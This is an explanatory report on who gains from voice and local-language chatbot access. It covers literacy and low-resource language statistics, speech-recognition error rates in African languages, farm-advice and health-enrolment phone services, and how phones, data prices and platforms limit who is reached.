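# Who gains most from voice and local-language access to capable chatbots

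## Who text chatbots leave out, and how a gain is measured

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The most capable ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models, which learn to predict how a passage of text continues and are then trained further to be useful in conversation. Most people type their questions and read the replies, which works well for someone who reads English, Spanish or Mandarin comfortably. Developers had a practical reason to start with these people, because models learn best in languages with plentiful text. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank analysis, that English alone accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. They estimate that, as of May 2025, visits to ChatGPT per internet user were nearly 50 times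 as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, a gap they attribute to the price of data and a lack of digital skills as well as language.

Developers, governments and charities have begun to offer chatbots with spoken questions and answers, machine translation, or models trained on languages that the large companies neglected. Whether a person gains from these depends on what kept them from using chatbots before, and how much they gain depends on where they would otherwise have gone for an answer.

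### What keeps people out

Some people cannot read at all. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, considers people literate if they can understand, read and write a short statement about daily life, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2025). By that standard, 88% of people aged 15 and over were literate in 2024, up from 86% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN's economic and social affairs department, puts the remainder at 739 million people. Nearly two-thirds of them are women, and six in ten live in sub-Saharan Africa or Central and Southern Asia.

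Average literacy rates hide large differences by sex, place and wealth. In sub-Saharan Africa, 69% of adults are literate, and there are 84 literate women for every 100 literate men. More than 40% of the region's women aged 25 to 64 cannot read, according to SCOPE's *Learning*, a page on UNESCO's education monitoring site, and in Mali fewer than 22% can. In India, more than half the women in the poorest fifth of households cannot read, according to *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026), a paper on a telephone service for such women.

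UNESCO's bar is low, though. A person who can read one sentence about her day may still get lost in a five-paragraph chatbot answer, so the 739 million leaves out many people who read a major language slowly. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) puts 57 million American adults in this position, 28% of the total, up from 18% a little over a decade earlier. They can mostly read but struggle with forms, complicated scheduling messages or prescription directions. According to SCOPE, one in ten adults in France, Italy and New Zealand are below the lowest level of functional literacy, as are one in four in Chile. Younger people are not obviously better off. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) reported that 31% of 15-year-olds across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell below the reading baseline in the 2025 PISA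 tests, which includes finding the main idea of a text. The tests and cut-offs differ too much to add these numbers together.

Capable people can also read slowly because they learned to read in a school language that they rarely use at home. About 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in the language they speak best, and the share reaches 90% in some low- and middle-income countries, according to a UNESCO report summarised in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *New UNESCO report calls for multilingual education*. Many of those people learned to read this way, but some read the school language very well, so the 40% is only a rough indication of how many people read slowly for this reason.

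Text chatbots also leave out people who read easily, but in a language that the models barely know. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech to train models on. Some have many speakers, such as Chichewa, which has millions in and around Malawi. Igbo has about 31 million speakers, most of them in Nigeria, but no more language models than Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers in France, according to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026). Some languages in California and Queensland, with about 50 speakers on average, have no model at all. The number of low-resource languages is therefore a poor guide to how many people speak them.

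Estimates of how many people are affected differ by a factor of more than three. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), written for the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, gives a figure of over 1.2 billion people whose languages are not high-resource. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language technology, says over 4 billion people have little or nothing digital in the languages they speak. Judging by the wording, CLEAR Global's figure should be the lower of the two, because fewer languages have almost nothing online than fall outside the high-resource group. The 1.2 billion figure is the more cautious, but even it overstates how many people depend on a low-resource language, because many speakers of these languages also read English, French, Arabic or another large language.

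van Esch, Lucassen and colleagues (2022), a team at Google, give a sense of scale in *Writing System and Speaker Metadata for 2,800+ Language Varieties*. They found around 2,000 languages with more than 10,000 speakers, 1,200 with more than 100,000 and 400 with more than a million. At the time, companies sold speech recognition and machine translation in only about 100. These counts are a useful check on *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), which identifies about 2,000 languages in vigorous daily use but almost absent online and describes them as having millions of speakers. That cannot be true of each one. If only 400 languages pass a million speakers, at least 1,600 of the 2,000 must be smaller.

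For speakers of some languages there is no agreed way to type a question in the first place. Ethnologue's *Language Development*, part of a reference catalogue of the world's languages, sorts 7,164 living languages by their standing:

- 486 (7%) have the support of institutions beyond the home and community, such as schools or governments.
- 1,740 (24%) are at an early stage of acquiring a writing system, a common standard and a modern vocabulary. Some speakers use written material, but it is not yet widespread.
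- 1,768 (25%) have vigorous spoken use in every generation and none of that development.
- The remaining 44% or so are endangered to some degree.

The 1,768 is not a list of unwritten languages. Omniglot, an online encyclopaedia of writing systems, cites other catalogues' counts of 4,065 languages with a written form, many of them rarely written, and 917 with none. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the catalogue ScriptSource has too little information on the script for another 2,586. Even where a script exists, nobody knows how many speakers can use it. Van Esch and colleagues looked for reliable figures on people who speak a language but don't read it, and found none. Any figure for people who read only a low-resource language, or who speak a language with no settled spelling, is therefore a guess.

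### Voice, translation and native support

Engineers treat speech, translation and native-language models as separate improvements, though they often arrive in a single product. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes speech tools and machine translation as separate parts of the interface, which a service combines according to the user's literacy, phone and language.

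Voice access adds speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and speech synthesis, which reads text aloud in an artificial voice, without changing the language model itself. This is enough for people who cannot read but speak a language the model already handles. FormBharo, a service being piloted in rural Maharashtra, is an example. It enrols low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme by phone. The caller answers one question at a time. Software transcribes her answer, a language model picks out the details, fixed rules check them and choose the next question, and a second model phrases that question for the artificial voice. When Dalmia and colleagues gave language models error-free Hindi transcripts of test answers, the best model, GPT-5.5, extracted the right details 99.8% of the time. This means the model handles Hindi well enough, at least for short answers on a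 form, and these women need spoken questions and accurate speech recognition to use it.

Slow readers of a major language benefit from the same change, and offering it to them takes little new work because their language already has speech tools. Voice also helps people who read well. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which both literate and low-literate users completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech interface than with a touch-tone menu.

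Pivot translation helps people who read a low-resource language, but on its own it does nothing for people who cannot read. Software translates the question into English, the model answers in English, and software translates the answer back, so the model can draw on everything it learned in English. Song and colleagues find that a model asked a question in a low-resource language tends to rely on documents in that language, which are few, and that its answer is often unreliable as a result. Translating the question first should avoid this bias, but each of the two translations can distort the meaning.

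Native support means that the model itself works in the language. *Soro* (2026) describes a family of models for Tajik, a language written in Cyrillic script and spoken mainly in Tajikistan. The models were adapted from an existing open model. A larger version runs on servers in the capital, Dushanbe, and a smaller one is meant for rural areas with poor connections. Tajik readers can ask questions and read answers in Tajik without going through English. Native support can also cut costs. Song and colleagues say that AI use in other languages can cost up to five times as much as in English, partly because models process unfamiliar words and alphabets less efficiently.

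| What keeps the person out | What helps most |
|---|---|
| Cannot read, speaks a major language | Voice |
| Reads a major language slowly | Voice, with native support if another language is stronger |
| Reads only a low-resource language | Translation or native support |
| Cannot read, speaks a low-resource language | Voice together with translation or native support |
| Speaks a language with no settled spelling | Direct speech-to-speech models, still at an early stage |

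The last row is the hard case. Speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis pass text to one another, so they cannot be chained together for a language without a usable written form (*Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI*, 2025). Adding more languages to the existing tools does not solve this. *Omnilingual ASR* extended speech recognition to more than 1,600 languages, but included only those with an established writing system. The alternative is a model that converts audio directly to audio. In mid-2025 such systems were in early testing for most African languages. There is some reason for optimism, since a mainly oral language may have many recordings even if it has little text. *Kakugo* (2026), on small models for low-resource languages, adds that most languages are spoken more than written, so speech may be the more natural interface even where a script exists.

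### Uplift and the size of a gain

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the chatbot than with the best help they would otherwise have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

The size of a measured gain depends on what the chatbot is compared with. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared beginners who had a language model with beginners who had only the internet. That is a sensible baseline for a student in a city, but for a woman who cannot read and has no internet, the right comparison is the radio, a neighbour or a visiting health worker.

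*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio instead: performance with AI divided by performance alone, so that 1.0 means no change and 5.0 means five times better. A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead about size. Suppose a chatbot raises one group's success rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 50% to 90%. The first ratio is 5.0 and the second only 1.8, yet the second group gains ten times as many successes. Nor does the ratio include the people who never get through to the service. For the question of who gains most, a product works better:

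*gain = chance of reaching the service × chance of a correct, understood answer × value of that answer over the next best source*

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the formula behaves.

| Person | Reach | Correct, understood answer | Value over next best source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City reader with web search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Non-reader with only a radio | 0.2 | 0.6 | 100 | 12 |
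| The same non-reader, with easier access | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 |

The city reader has better reach and accuracy but gains less, because a web search would have told her most of what the chatbot does. The result depends heavily on this third factor, the value the answer adds. If the answer were worth 50 to the non-reader instead of 100, her gain would fall to 6, below the city reader's. Even at 100, her gain would also fall below the city reader's if her chance of getting through dropped below 13.5%. That chance depends largely on phones, prices and networks.

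The gain here is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never manage to use the service. Among those who get through, non-readers gain 60 and city readers gain 9. A trial that hands out working phones will measure a gain closer to the 60 than to the 12, and a planner who applies that result to the whole population will expect far too much.

The formula so far treats a wrong answer as worth nothing, and some wrong answers are worse than that. A farmer who hears the wrong pesticide dose may lose the crop. The fuller version subtracts this cost:

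*gain = reach × (chance of a correct answer × its value − chance of a harmful answer × its cost)*

Suppose all of the non-reader's wrong answers, 40% of the total, do harm worth 200 each. The bracket becomes 60 − 80 = −20, and her gain at a reach of 0.2 is −4. Better access then makes her worse off, since raising her reach to 0.5 lowers the gain to −10. If only a quarter of the wrong answers do harm and she ignores the rest, her gain at a reach of 0.2 is +8, about the same as the city reader's 8.1. If accuracy rises to 80% and every wrong answer still does harm, her gain at a reach of 0.5 is +20.

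If the non-reader gets correct answers 60% of the time and every error is harmful, she loses overall once a bad answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. For the city reader, at 90% accuracy, that threshold is nine times, and she can check a doubtful answer with a search. The non-reader has no other source, which makes a good answer so valuable to her but also leaves her unable to catch a bad one.

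The formula also counts gains that come from harming others. Take a swindler who wants to write to victims in a language he does not speak, again with invented numbers. He has a phone and some money, so his reach is 0.9, and the chatbot gives him a usable message 70% of the time. If he could easily have hired a bilingual accomplice, the chatbot's message might be worth only 5 more to him, and his gain is about 3. If he knew nobody who spoke the language, it might be worth 50, and his gain is about 32. A bad answer does him little harm, because a victim who finds the message clumsy ignores it, so he can tolerate a level of accuracy that would be dangerous for the farmer. Safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a chatbot from helping with harm, mainly reduce his 70%.

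## How a spoken question in a local language becomes an answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* gives the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls an advice service when the rains are late and asks, in Swahili, when she should plant. The paper reports on the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project that the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Between late 2023 and early 2025, five teams built farm-advice services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and all five ended up with much the same chain of programs. At least four models process the farmer's question, and she hears the answer five to eight seconds after she asks.

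### From her voice to a reply

Her phone sends audio of her question to the service. Many of the teams first run a small program that detects speech and cuts out the silence, so later steps have less audio to process. One team added a filter for background noise. Speech recognition then turns the audio into Swahili text. Other people talking can make this step fail. ICTworks describes a trial of Dukawalla, a voice tool that business owners used to record their sales, in which one owner's neighbour was speaking French nearby. The software could not determine which language to transcribe and failed completely.

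Most of the AIEP teams then used pivot translation, because their language models worked mainly in English. Translation can magnify small mistakes in the transcript. The recognition software transcribed *mushraum*, a Hindi word for "mushroom", as the similar-sounding *machchharon*, the translation software turned that into "mosquitoes", and the search returned nothing relevant. Translation errors also occurred without a recognition error. The Hindi word for paddy has two spellings, *dhaan* and *dhan*, and the translation systems from Google and from Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, translated some variants as "money".

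Once the question is in English, a classifier labels it as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and the service fetches the forecast. It then searches a library of farming manuals for relevant passages and gives the question, forecast and passages to a language model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the team decide what the model draws on and check afterwards where an answer came from. Filling the library is slow. Teams collected from dozens to more than 100 sources, and qualified staff had to vet them for outdated or irrelevant advice. Most good material is in English, which is another reason to translate the questions, although Viamo, the company behind the Ask Viamo Anything hotline, and its partner Sahaj built a version that could also use Swahili documents.

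*KrishokBondhu* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar phone service, built for farmers in Bangladesh, that works in Bengali throughout. Its library holds about 2,500 pages of handbooks and manuals, some of them poor scans. Agricultural experts rated 72.7% of its test answers as high quality, 9.1% as moderate and 18.2% as poor. Most of the poor answers were on topics that the library barely covered. The percentages match 8, 1 and 2 answers out of 11, so the test may have included only 11 answers.

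One of the paper's sample answers also appears to contain a serious mistake. The recommended starting dose for onions is 1 kg of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, per hectare, when the usual amount is a couple of hundred kilograms. The figure would be about right for a decimal, a Bangladeshi land unit of some 40 square metres, so the wrong unit may have come from a scanned page or from the model, and a farmer on the phone would have no way of knowing.

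In the Kenyan example, the system translates the answer back into Swahili and reads it out in a synthesized voice. Msingi AI's *Sauti Ya Kenya*, by a Kenyan team that is building its own Swahili voice, reports that AI assistants speak the language with a distinctly foreign accent and fail when a sentence switches into English. The farmer may still understand a foreign accent, but a long answer might be too hard to follow. In Ameen and colleagues' comparison with an older system, KrishokBondhu's answers averaged 692 characters, which takes most of a minute to read aloud, and a caller cannot scroll back.

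The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the AIEP services, and 33% said the information was not easy to understand. Farmers with less schooling were more likely to say this. The share is probably higher among ordinary smallholders, since 30% of respondents had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification.

### What a word error rate counts

Researchers usually score speech recognition by comparing the software's transcript with one that a person has made:

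*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken*

Added words count as errors, so the rate can go above 100%.

Two transcripts with the same error rate can differ in whether they keep the speaker's meaning. Suppose a farmer asks, "The agro-dealer told me not to spray these beans again before the harvest, so what should I do about beetles?" If the software drops "not" from this twenty-word question, the error rate is 5%, and the language model receives a question in which the dealer recommended spraying. If it drops "these" instead, the error rate is still 5%, but the meaning is the same. One wrong word can also change a dose. The right answer to "I have a twenty litre sprayer and the label says fifteen millilitres per litre, so how much should I pour?" is 300 millilitres. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the answer becomes one litre.

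In Swahili, the software has even less sound to work with, because a negative can be a single syllable inside a verb. *Nipulize* means "should I spray" and *nisipulize* means "should I not spray".

Word error rate can also make a usable transcript look terrible. Dalmia and colleagues, who built the Hindi enrolment service FormBharo, compared five speech recognition systems on 380 recorded answers. One of them, Scribe v2, had a word error rate of 83.5%, which would normally mean the transcripts were unusable. When they had a language model discard mismatches where the two versions meant the same or sounded alike, the rate fell to 6.2%. Much of the disagreement was over how to write something down. For example, a person's name can have several accepted spellings, and a phone number can appear in digits or in words.

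The ranking also changed. Nova-3 had the lowest ordinary error rate of the five but the second-highest corrected one. The corrected measure has its own weakness, because *machchharon* also sounds a lot like *mushraum*, and a lenient judge might accept the substitution.

### How well software recognises African speech

Swahili has the best result, a word error rate of 3.24%, against 8.3% for the best earlier academic system (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026, *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR*). The test used 1,000 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and none of the speakers appeared in the training data. People reading a prepared sentence hesitate less than people working out what to ask, and they rarely change language halfway through.

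*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested speech recognition on unscripted speech in 20 African languages, including podcasts, interviews and recorded conversations. It reports average word error rates for 14 of the languages. Sahara-v2, which specialises in African speech, had the lowest at 23.78%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash had 32.13%, and the largest of the *Omnilingual ASR* models in the test had 32.20%. All three did far better on Swahili than on most of the other languages, with error rates between 7% and 8%. In Fulani, which is spoken across West Africa, even the best of the three got more than a third of the words wrong.

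The AfriVox results don't support attributing the gap between 3.24% and 7% in Swahili to the difference between reading aloud and talking. Sahara-v2 had a higher error rate on the older, mostly read-aloud Swahili recordings (14.16%) than on the natural ones (7.09%). Awobade and colleagues suspect that some of the newer recordings resemble or overlap with the models' training data. Averaged over the 14 languages, Sahara-v2 did do worse on natural speech (23.78%) than on read speech (20.55%), but Gemini 3 Flash did better on natural speech. The choice of test recordings seems to matter at least as much as whether people were reading.

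Sahara-v2 had a higher error rate on sentences containing a number (20.32%) or a name (23.11%) than on general speech (16.12%). These rates cover every word in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number itself was wrong, which a farmer asking about a dose would want to know.

The scores are probably inflated, for a few reasons. All three authors work at Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. To find faulty recordings, they listened to those on which their best model did unusually badly, and they discarded about 10% of the total. This is a reasonable way to find bad audio, but it tends to favour the model used to pick the recordings. They also told the software which language to expect whenever it accepted a hint, whereas a hotline that serves several languages would have to ask the caller or guess.

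Many callers mix languages. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum interviewed Kenyan voice developers and researchers in November 2026, and *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026) reports on the interviews in Chinese. Catherine Mangare, a doctoral candidate at Okayama University, said that speakers can switch between Swahili and English within a sentence or even a word, and that accents change how people pronounce place names. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University said it is hard to keep up with Sheng, an urban mixture built on Swahili, because its vocabulary keeps changing and collections of recordings go out of date.

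林 also reports that Msingi AI ran into some of this when it tested Nia, a phone agent, with Kenyan farmers for a week. The farmers could switch between Swahili and English. The developers encountered background noise and occasional made-up answers, and have since worked on getting Nia to ask again when it misses something.

Companies have started to work on speech that mixes languages. IT-Online reports that Sahara v2.5, a newer version of Intron's model, recognises speech that mixes two languages, across 12 African languages, and that another model follows speakers who switch between Kinyarwanda, English and French. These are Intron's claims about its own products.

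### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that speech recognition preserves what matters in the farmer's question 85% of the time and translation into English 95% of the time. The lookup and the model together give a correct answer 90% of the time, and translation back with speech synthesis delivers it intact 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that she hears a correct answer is

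*0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69*

Almost a third of callers would get a bad answer, although no step fails more than 15% of the time.

If a question depends on three words, such as the crop, the number and "not", a 5% word error rate gives a 0.95³, or about 0.86, chance of getting all three right, which is close to the 0.85. The table repeats this calculation with the measured error rates and keeps the values for the other three steps unchanged.

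| Recordings | System | Word error rate | Three key words all correct | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, read aloud | Mutisya and Mugane's model | 3.24% | 91% | 74% |
| Swahili, natural speech | Sahara-v2 | 7.09% | 80% | 65% |
| Swahili, clips about farming | Sahara-v2 | 13.6% | 64% | 52% |
| Yoruba, natural speech | Sahara-v2 | 27.12% | 39% | 31% |
| Fulani, natural speech | Sahara-v2 | 35.16% | 27% | 22% |

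The last two columns are rough. The figures in the lower rows are probably too high, because names and numbers are harder than average words and translation is unlikely to work as well for Fulani as for Swahili. The farming row is also unreliable, because Awobade and colleagues used software to label the clips by subject, and fewer than half of its labels were right when people checked them. A language model can often work out a garbled word from the rest of the sentence, which could also make the figures too low.

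FormBharo is one of the few systems whose components have been tested together. Dalmia and colleagues simulated 960 calls and counted how many fields of a 12-field enrolment form ended up correct. GPT-5.5 filled in 99.95% of fields correctly from error-free transcripts and 89.37% from transcripts by the speech recogniser Scribe v2. The median model lost 7.38 percentage points with Scribe v2 and 13.56 with Nova-3, another speech recogniser. The largest drop was about 41 points, for GLM-5.1 with Scribe v2. A model that gets 92.5% of fields right still averages nearly one wrong field per form.

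Errors did not always accumulate. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes in about 4% of its extractions from error-free transcripts, all of them numbers written in the wrong data format. The fixed rules that check each answer corrected the format, and the finished forms were 100% right. GPT-5.4-mini extracted details more accurately from Scribe v2's transcripts (96.76%) than from the error-free ones (92.34%). The multiplication above therefore illustrates how errors can accumulate, but it is a poor way to predict how any particular service will perform. Dalmia and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the whole chain. Their test used scripted answers from five speakers, whereas real callers correct themselves and give half-answers.

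A service can recover some of the loss by reading the question back. If farmers catch two out of three recognition errors when they hear something like "You want to know whether to spray beans again before the harvest", the success rate of the first step rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and that of the whole chain from 0.69 to 0.77. The call takes longer and costs more. Fixed rules can also catch some errors. FormBharo, for example, rejects a phone number that doesn't have ten digits, but a format rule can't catch a misheard dose such as "fifty millilitres", because it is still well formed.

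The 0.69 figure also depends on the farmer understanding what she hears. If half of the 33% in the AIEP survey who found the information hard to understand misunderstood it, the figure would fall to about 0.58. That is close to the 60% assumed for the non-reader in the earlier worked example, where harmful errors could leave her worse off.

### Recording a language that has little data

Digital Green, the nonprofit behind the Farmer.Chat advice service, worked with Karya and Gooey.ai to add Gikuyu, which millions of Kenyans speak. They collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 of those hours. The project's reported pass rate of 81% presumably applies only to the recordings they checked, since 76 hours is 28% of the total. The partners used this data to adapt MMS, an open speech model from Meta, into the best Gikuyu recognition software available at the time.

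When the AIEP team connected its speech recognition system to translation software, the combined system did much worse than expected from the recognition scores. A language model graded the translations on a scale where 1 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 0.4 meant that some of the meaning survived, and 0 meant nonsense. The team suggests inconsistent spelling as one possible cause. Written Gikuyu puts a tilde over some u's and i's, but some people and programs use a plain bar instead, and there is no standard spelling. Gikuyu readers can cope with either mark, but the translation models gave substantially different translations depending on which one they received. If the marks were the whole problem, a few lines of code to swap one for the other might fix it.

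The Swahili model needed far less speech with checked transcripts. Mutisya and Mugane used 20,000 transcribed clips, about 11 hours. They first trained a model on transcribed speech, then ran it on a large amount of untranscribed Swahili audio and kept the transcripts in which the model's confidence was above 75%. They trained further on those transcripts and finished with the 11 hours of human ones. With 5,000 clips, about three hours, the same method reached 10.89%.

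The baseline for measuring the benefit of the extra audio was a model trained on 50,000 clips without it, which had an error rate of 17.71%. Other researchers had already reached a much lower rate of 8.3% on Common Voice, so the extra audio may have helped less than the comparison suggests.

Swahili also had a head start because the model Mutisya and Mugane began with had already learned from 4.5 million hours of audio in 104 languages, including Swahili. They advise others to use the method only when the first model has an error rate below 25%, and they think that above 40% the mistakes in the machine-made transcripts may outweigh the benefit. The lowest error rates on AfriVox-v2 for Fulani and Akan are 35% and 31%. Languages like these will need more human transcription before they can use the method, even though it is meant for languages with little data.

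Larger speech collections are on the way. According to Techsoma Africa, the African Next Voices project has gathered 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa directly from native speakers instead of relying on existing digital text. Collectors often show people a picture or ask them an open question, because the responses are closer to how callers talk than sentences read aloud. Native speakers then transcribe the recordings and mark where the speaker switches languages.

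A newer programme, LINGUA Africa, has chosen 26 projects that cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). Its backers include Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org (Bwire, 2026, *Africa’s AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People*). The Gikuyu case suggests that they should pay for translation data and agreed spellings as well as recordings.

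### Delay and cost

All the AIEP teams struggled to deliver spoken replies consistently within five seconds, already a long silence on the phone. Each model in the chain takes time, and so does sending audio to a distant data centre. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from about four minutes to just under ten seconds, mainly by using models hosted within the country and sending smaller audio files.

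Dalmia and colleagues required the FormBharo model that picks out the details to reply within five seconds in 95% of cases and fill in at least 90% of the fields correctly. Gemini Pro was the most accurate with Scribe v2's transcripts, at 93.47%, but it was too slow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93.01%, but they chose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was half a point less accurate but faster, and cost less than half as much per turn. The same model also writes a short acknowledgement, which the artificial voice speaks while the rest of the system is working so that the caller doesn't wait in silence.

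Prices varied more than accuracy did. Mistral Medium 3.5 picked out the details with 91.84% accuracy at $0.0080 a turn, and GPT-5.4-mini did so with 90.10% accuracy at $0.0011. A ten-turn call would therefore cost 8 cents with Mistral and about 1 cent with GPT, a difference of roughly $70,000 for a programme that enrols a million mothers with one such call each. Transcription was cheaper, at 17 cents for the whole set of test recordings with Scribe v2. Phone charges and speech synthesis are extra.

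The language of the text also affects the cost, because providers usually charge by the token. Tokens are the whole words or pieces of words in which language models process text. The software that splits text into tokens was trained mostly on languages with plentiful text, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in Gikuyu or Amharic may take several. This partly explains the gap of up to five times that Song and colleagues describe.

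In a service that looks up documents, the retrieved passages use far more tokens than the question. Five passages of 300 tokens each come to 1,500 tokens in English, and the same content could take up to 7,500 in the worst-served languages, while a farmer's question adds a few dozen at most. Keeping the manuals in English and translating only the question and the answer therefore saves money, but it adds two steps where the meaning can be distorted.

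### Working in the language directly

In the illustrative chain, the steps after speech recognition all succeed about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). A model that skipped translation and answered in the farmer's language would do better only if it got more than 81% of its answers right.

Language models seem to give good answers in English. The AIEP team tested several leading models on 114 questions that had reference answers from agronomists in Kenya and India. The agronomists rated all of the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. The questions were in tidy written English, which is the easiest case.

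The evidence for other languages is thinner. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* reports that the best models can already combine translation and answering in Swahili and Hindi. It also finds that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 improved substantially on some tasks in some but not all low-resource languages, and that open models still lag well behind. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. FormBharo's near-perfect scores on error-free Hindi transcripts are encouraging, but picking a district name out of a short answer is much easier than advising on a crop disease. Dropping the translation step already looks reasonable for Swahili and Hindi, but developers would have to test it with native speakers before relying on it for Gikuyu or Bhojpuri.

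A bigger change is to drop the text as well. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini can take in and produce speech directly, so one model call replaces four or more. The reply should come sooner, and there is no transcript that could drop a word like "not". But the AIEP team points to research showing that models still reason better over text than over speech on many complex questions. Gemini 3 Flash also had an error rate of 36.73% on AfriVox's farming clips, compared with 16.11% for Sahara-v2. That is another reason for caution, though not a conclusive one, since a model could get many words wrong in a transcript and still produce the right answer.

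*Sauti Halisi* (O'Brian, 2026) takes a halfway option, adapting a general model to translate colloquial Swahili speech directly into English text. This removes the Swahili transcript, where Sheng and language mixing cause the most trouble, but keeps an English text for the rest of the chain to use.

Direct models also take in details about a speaker that a transcript leaves out. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower marks than American and British speakers who had read out the same words. A model that received only a correct transcript would have had identical text for all of them. Accents cause errors in the chain too, but there they show up as wrong words in the text, which a developer can find. The AIEP team could explain why a question about mushrooms brought back nothing useful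 because each step left text they could inspect. With a direct model, they would have had only recordings of the question and the answer.

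## How phones, prices and platforms decide who is reached

The bean farmer in Embu could ask about the rains only because she had a phone, a signal and a call she could afford. These conditions largely determine how likely a person is to reach the service, and better speech recognition doesn't help someone who lacks them. A chatbot app, a WhatsApp voice note and an ordinary phone call differ in what the user needs, who pays, and which company can block the service.

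### What a person needs before she can ask

Viamo, a company that runs phone information lines, first tried its chatbot hotline in Zambia. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande 2025), a case study for the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports that more than 10% of Zambians live outside the range of any mobile broadband network. Only 31 countries have a coverage gap that wide.

Where there is a network, the lack of a smartphone is the more common obstacle. Nearly 90% of Zambia's mobile connections are 3G or 4G, but only about half are on smartphones. A connection is roughly a SIM card, and better-off people often have more than one, so the share of Zambians who own a smartphone is probably below half. GSMA expects smartphones to make up nearly 80% of connections by 2030, but handset prices could slow this growth. On GSMA's index of mobile connectivity, Zambia scores 28.4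 out of 100 for handset affordability, and 15.1 for the poorest 40% of the population. These scores are not percentages of people who can buy a phone, but they suggest that the poorest will get smartphones last.

Deshpande also lists the cost of data as a persistent problem, although speech uses little. At 16 kilobits a second, a common rate for compressed speech, a 30-second question and a one-minute reply use about 180 kilobytes, so a 100-megabyte bundle would cover more than 500 exchanges. The difficulty is having data when a question comes up, since people with little money tend to buy small bundles that run out or expire. WhatsApp has an advantage here because, as ICTworks notes, mobile operators have often let customers use it without paying for data, which they rarely do for a chatbot app.

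Women face more of these obstacles than men. Zambia scores 48.7 out of 100 for gender equality in phone ownership and mobile internet use. Many women share a phone with their household, so what they can ask depends partly on who else might see it. A voice note stays in the chat, where others can play it, while a call leaves only a number in the call log. Zambian users told GSMA interviewers that they felt safer because nobody could link their phone number to a particular question.

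Perhaps for this reason, women made up 66.2% of callers to Viamo's Zambian line between 2015 and September 2024, despite the gap in phone ownership. Callers reported their own sex, and neither Viamo nor GSMA checked it. Viamo's clients also pay for recordings on subjects such as family planning and domestic violence, which may attract more women than a general service would.

### App, voice note or phone call

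The smartphone app gives access to the most capable chatbots and can also take photos, for example of a diseased leaf. The large companies offer free versions with usage limits, so the price of the chatbot seldom keeps poor users out. They still need a smartphone, data, an account, and either enough reading ability to get through the sign-up screens or someone to help.

On WhatsApp she needs the same phone but no new app or account, and she probably already knows how to send a voice note. She can replay the answer, which helps when it is long. She also doesn't expect an instant response, so the delay that troubled the farm-advice teams matters less than it does on a call.

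A phone call works on any handset and without the internet. But the caller cannot replay the answer or send a photo, and ordinary phone lines carry a narrow range of sound frequencies, which makes speech recognition harder.

| | Smartphone app | WhatsApp voice note | Ordinary phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and network | Smartphone with mobile internet | Smartphone with mobile internet | Any phone with a signal |
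| Cost to the user | Data | Data, sometimes free | Free up to a limit, if an operator agrees |
| Cost to the provider | Running the models | Running the models, plus a fee per reply since October 2026 | Running the models, plus call charges |
| Reading | For sign-up, at least | Little | None |
| Who controls access | The chatbot company | Meta | The mobile operator |

Of the ways to reach a chatbot, a phone call costs the user least and probably costs the provider most. In Zambia, customers of the operator MTN can make ten free calls a month to Viamo's line. After that, MTN charges them a small amount per call, and Viamo pays a fee as well. People with another operator's SIM card cannot use the line.

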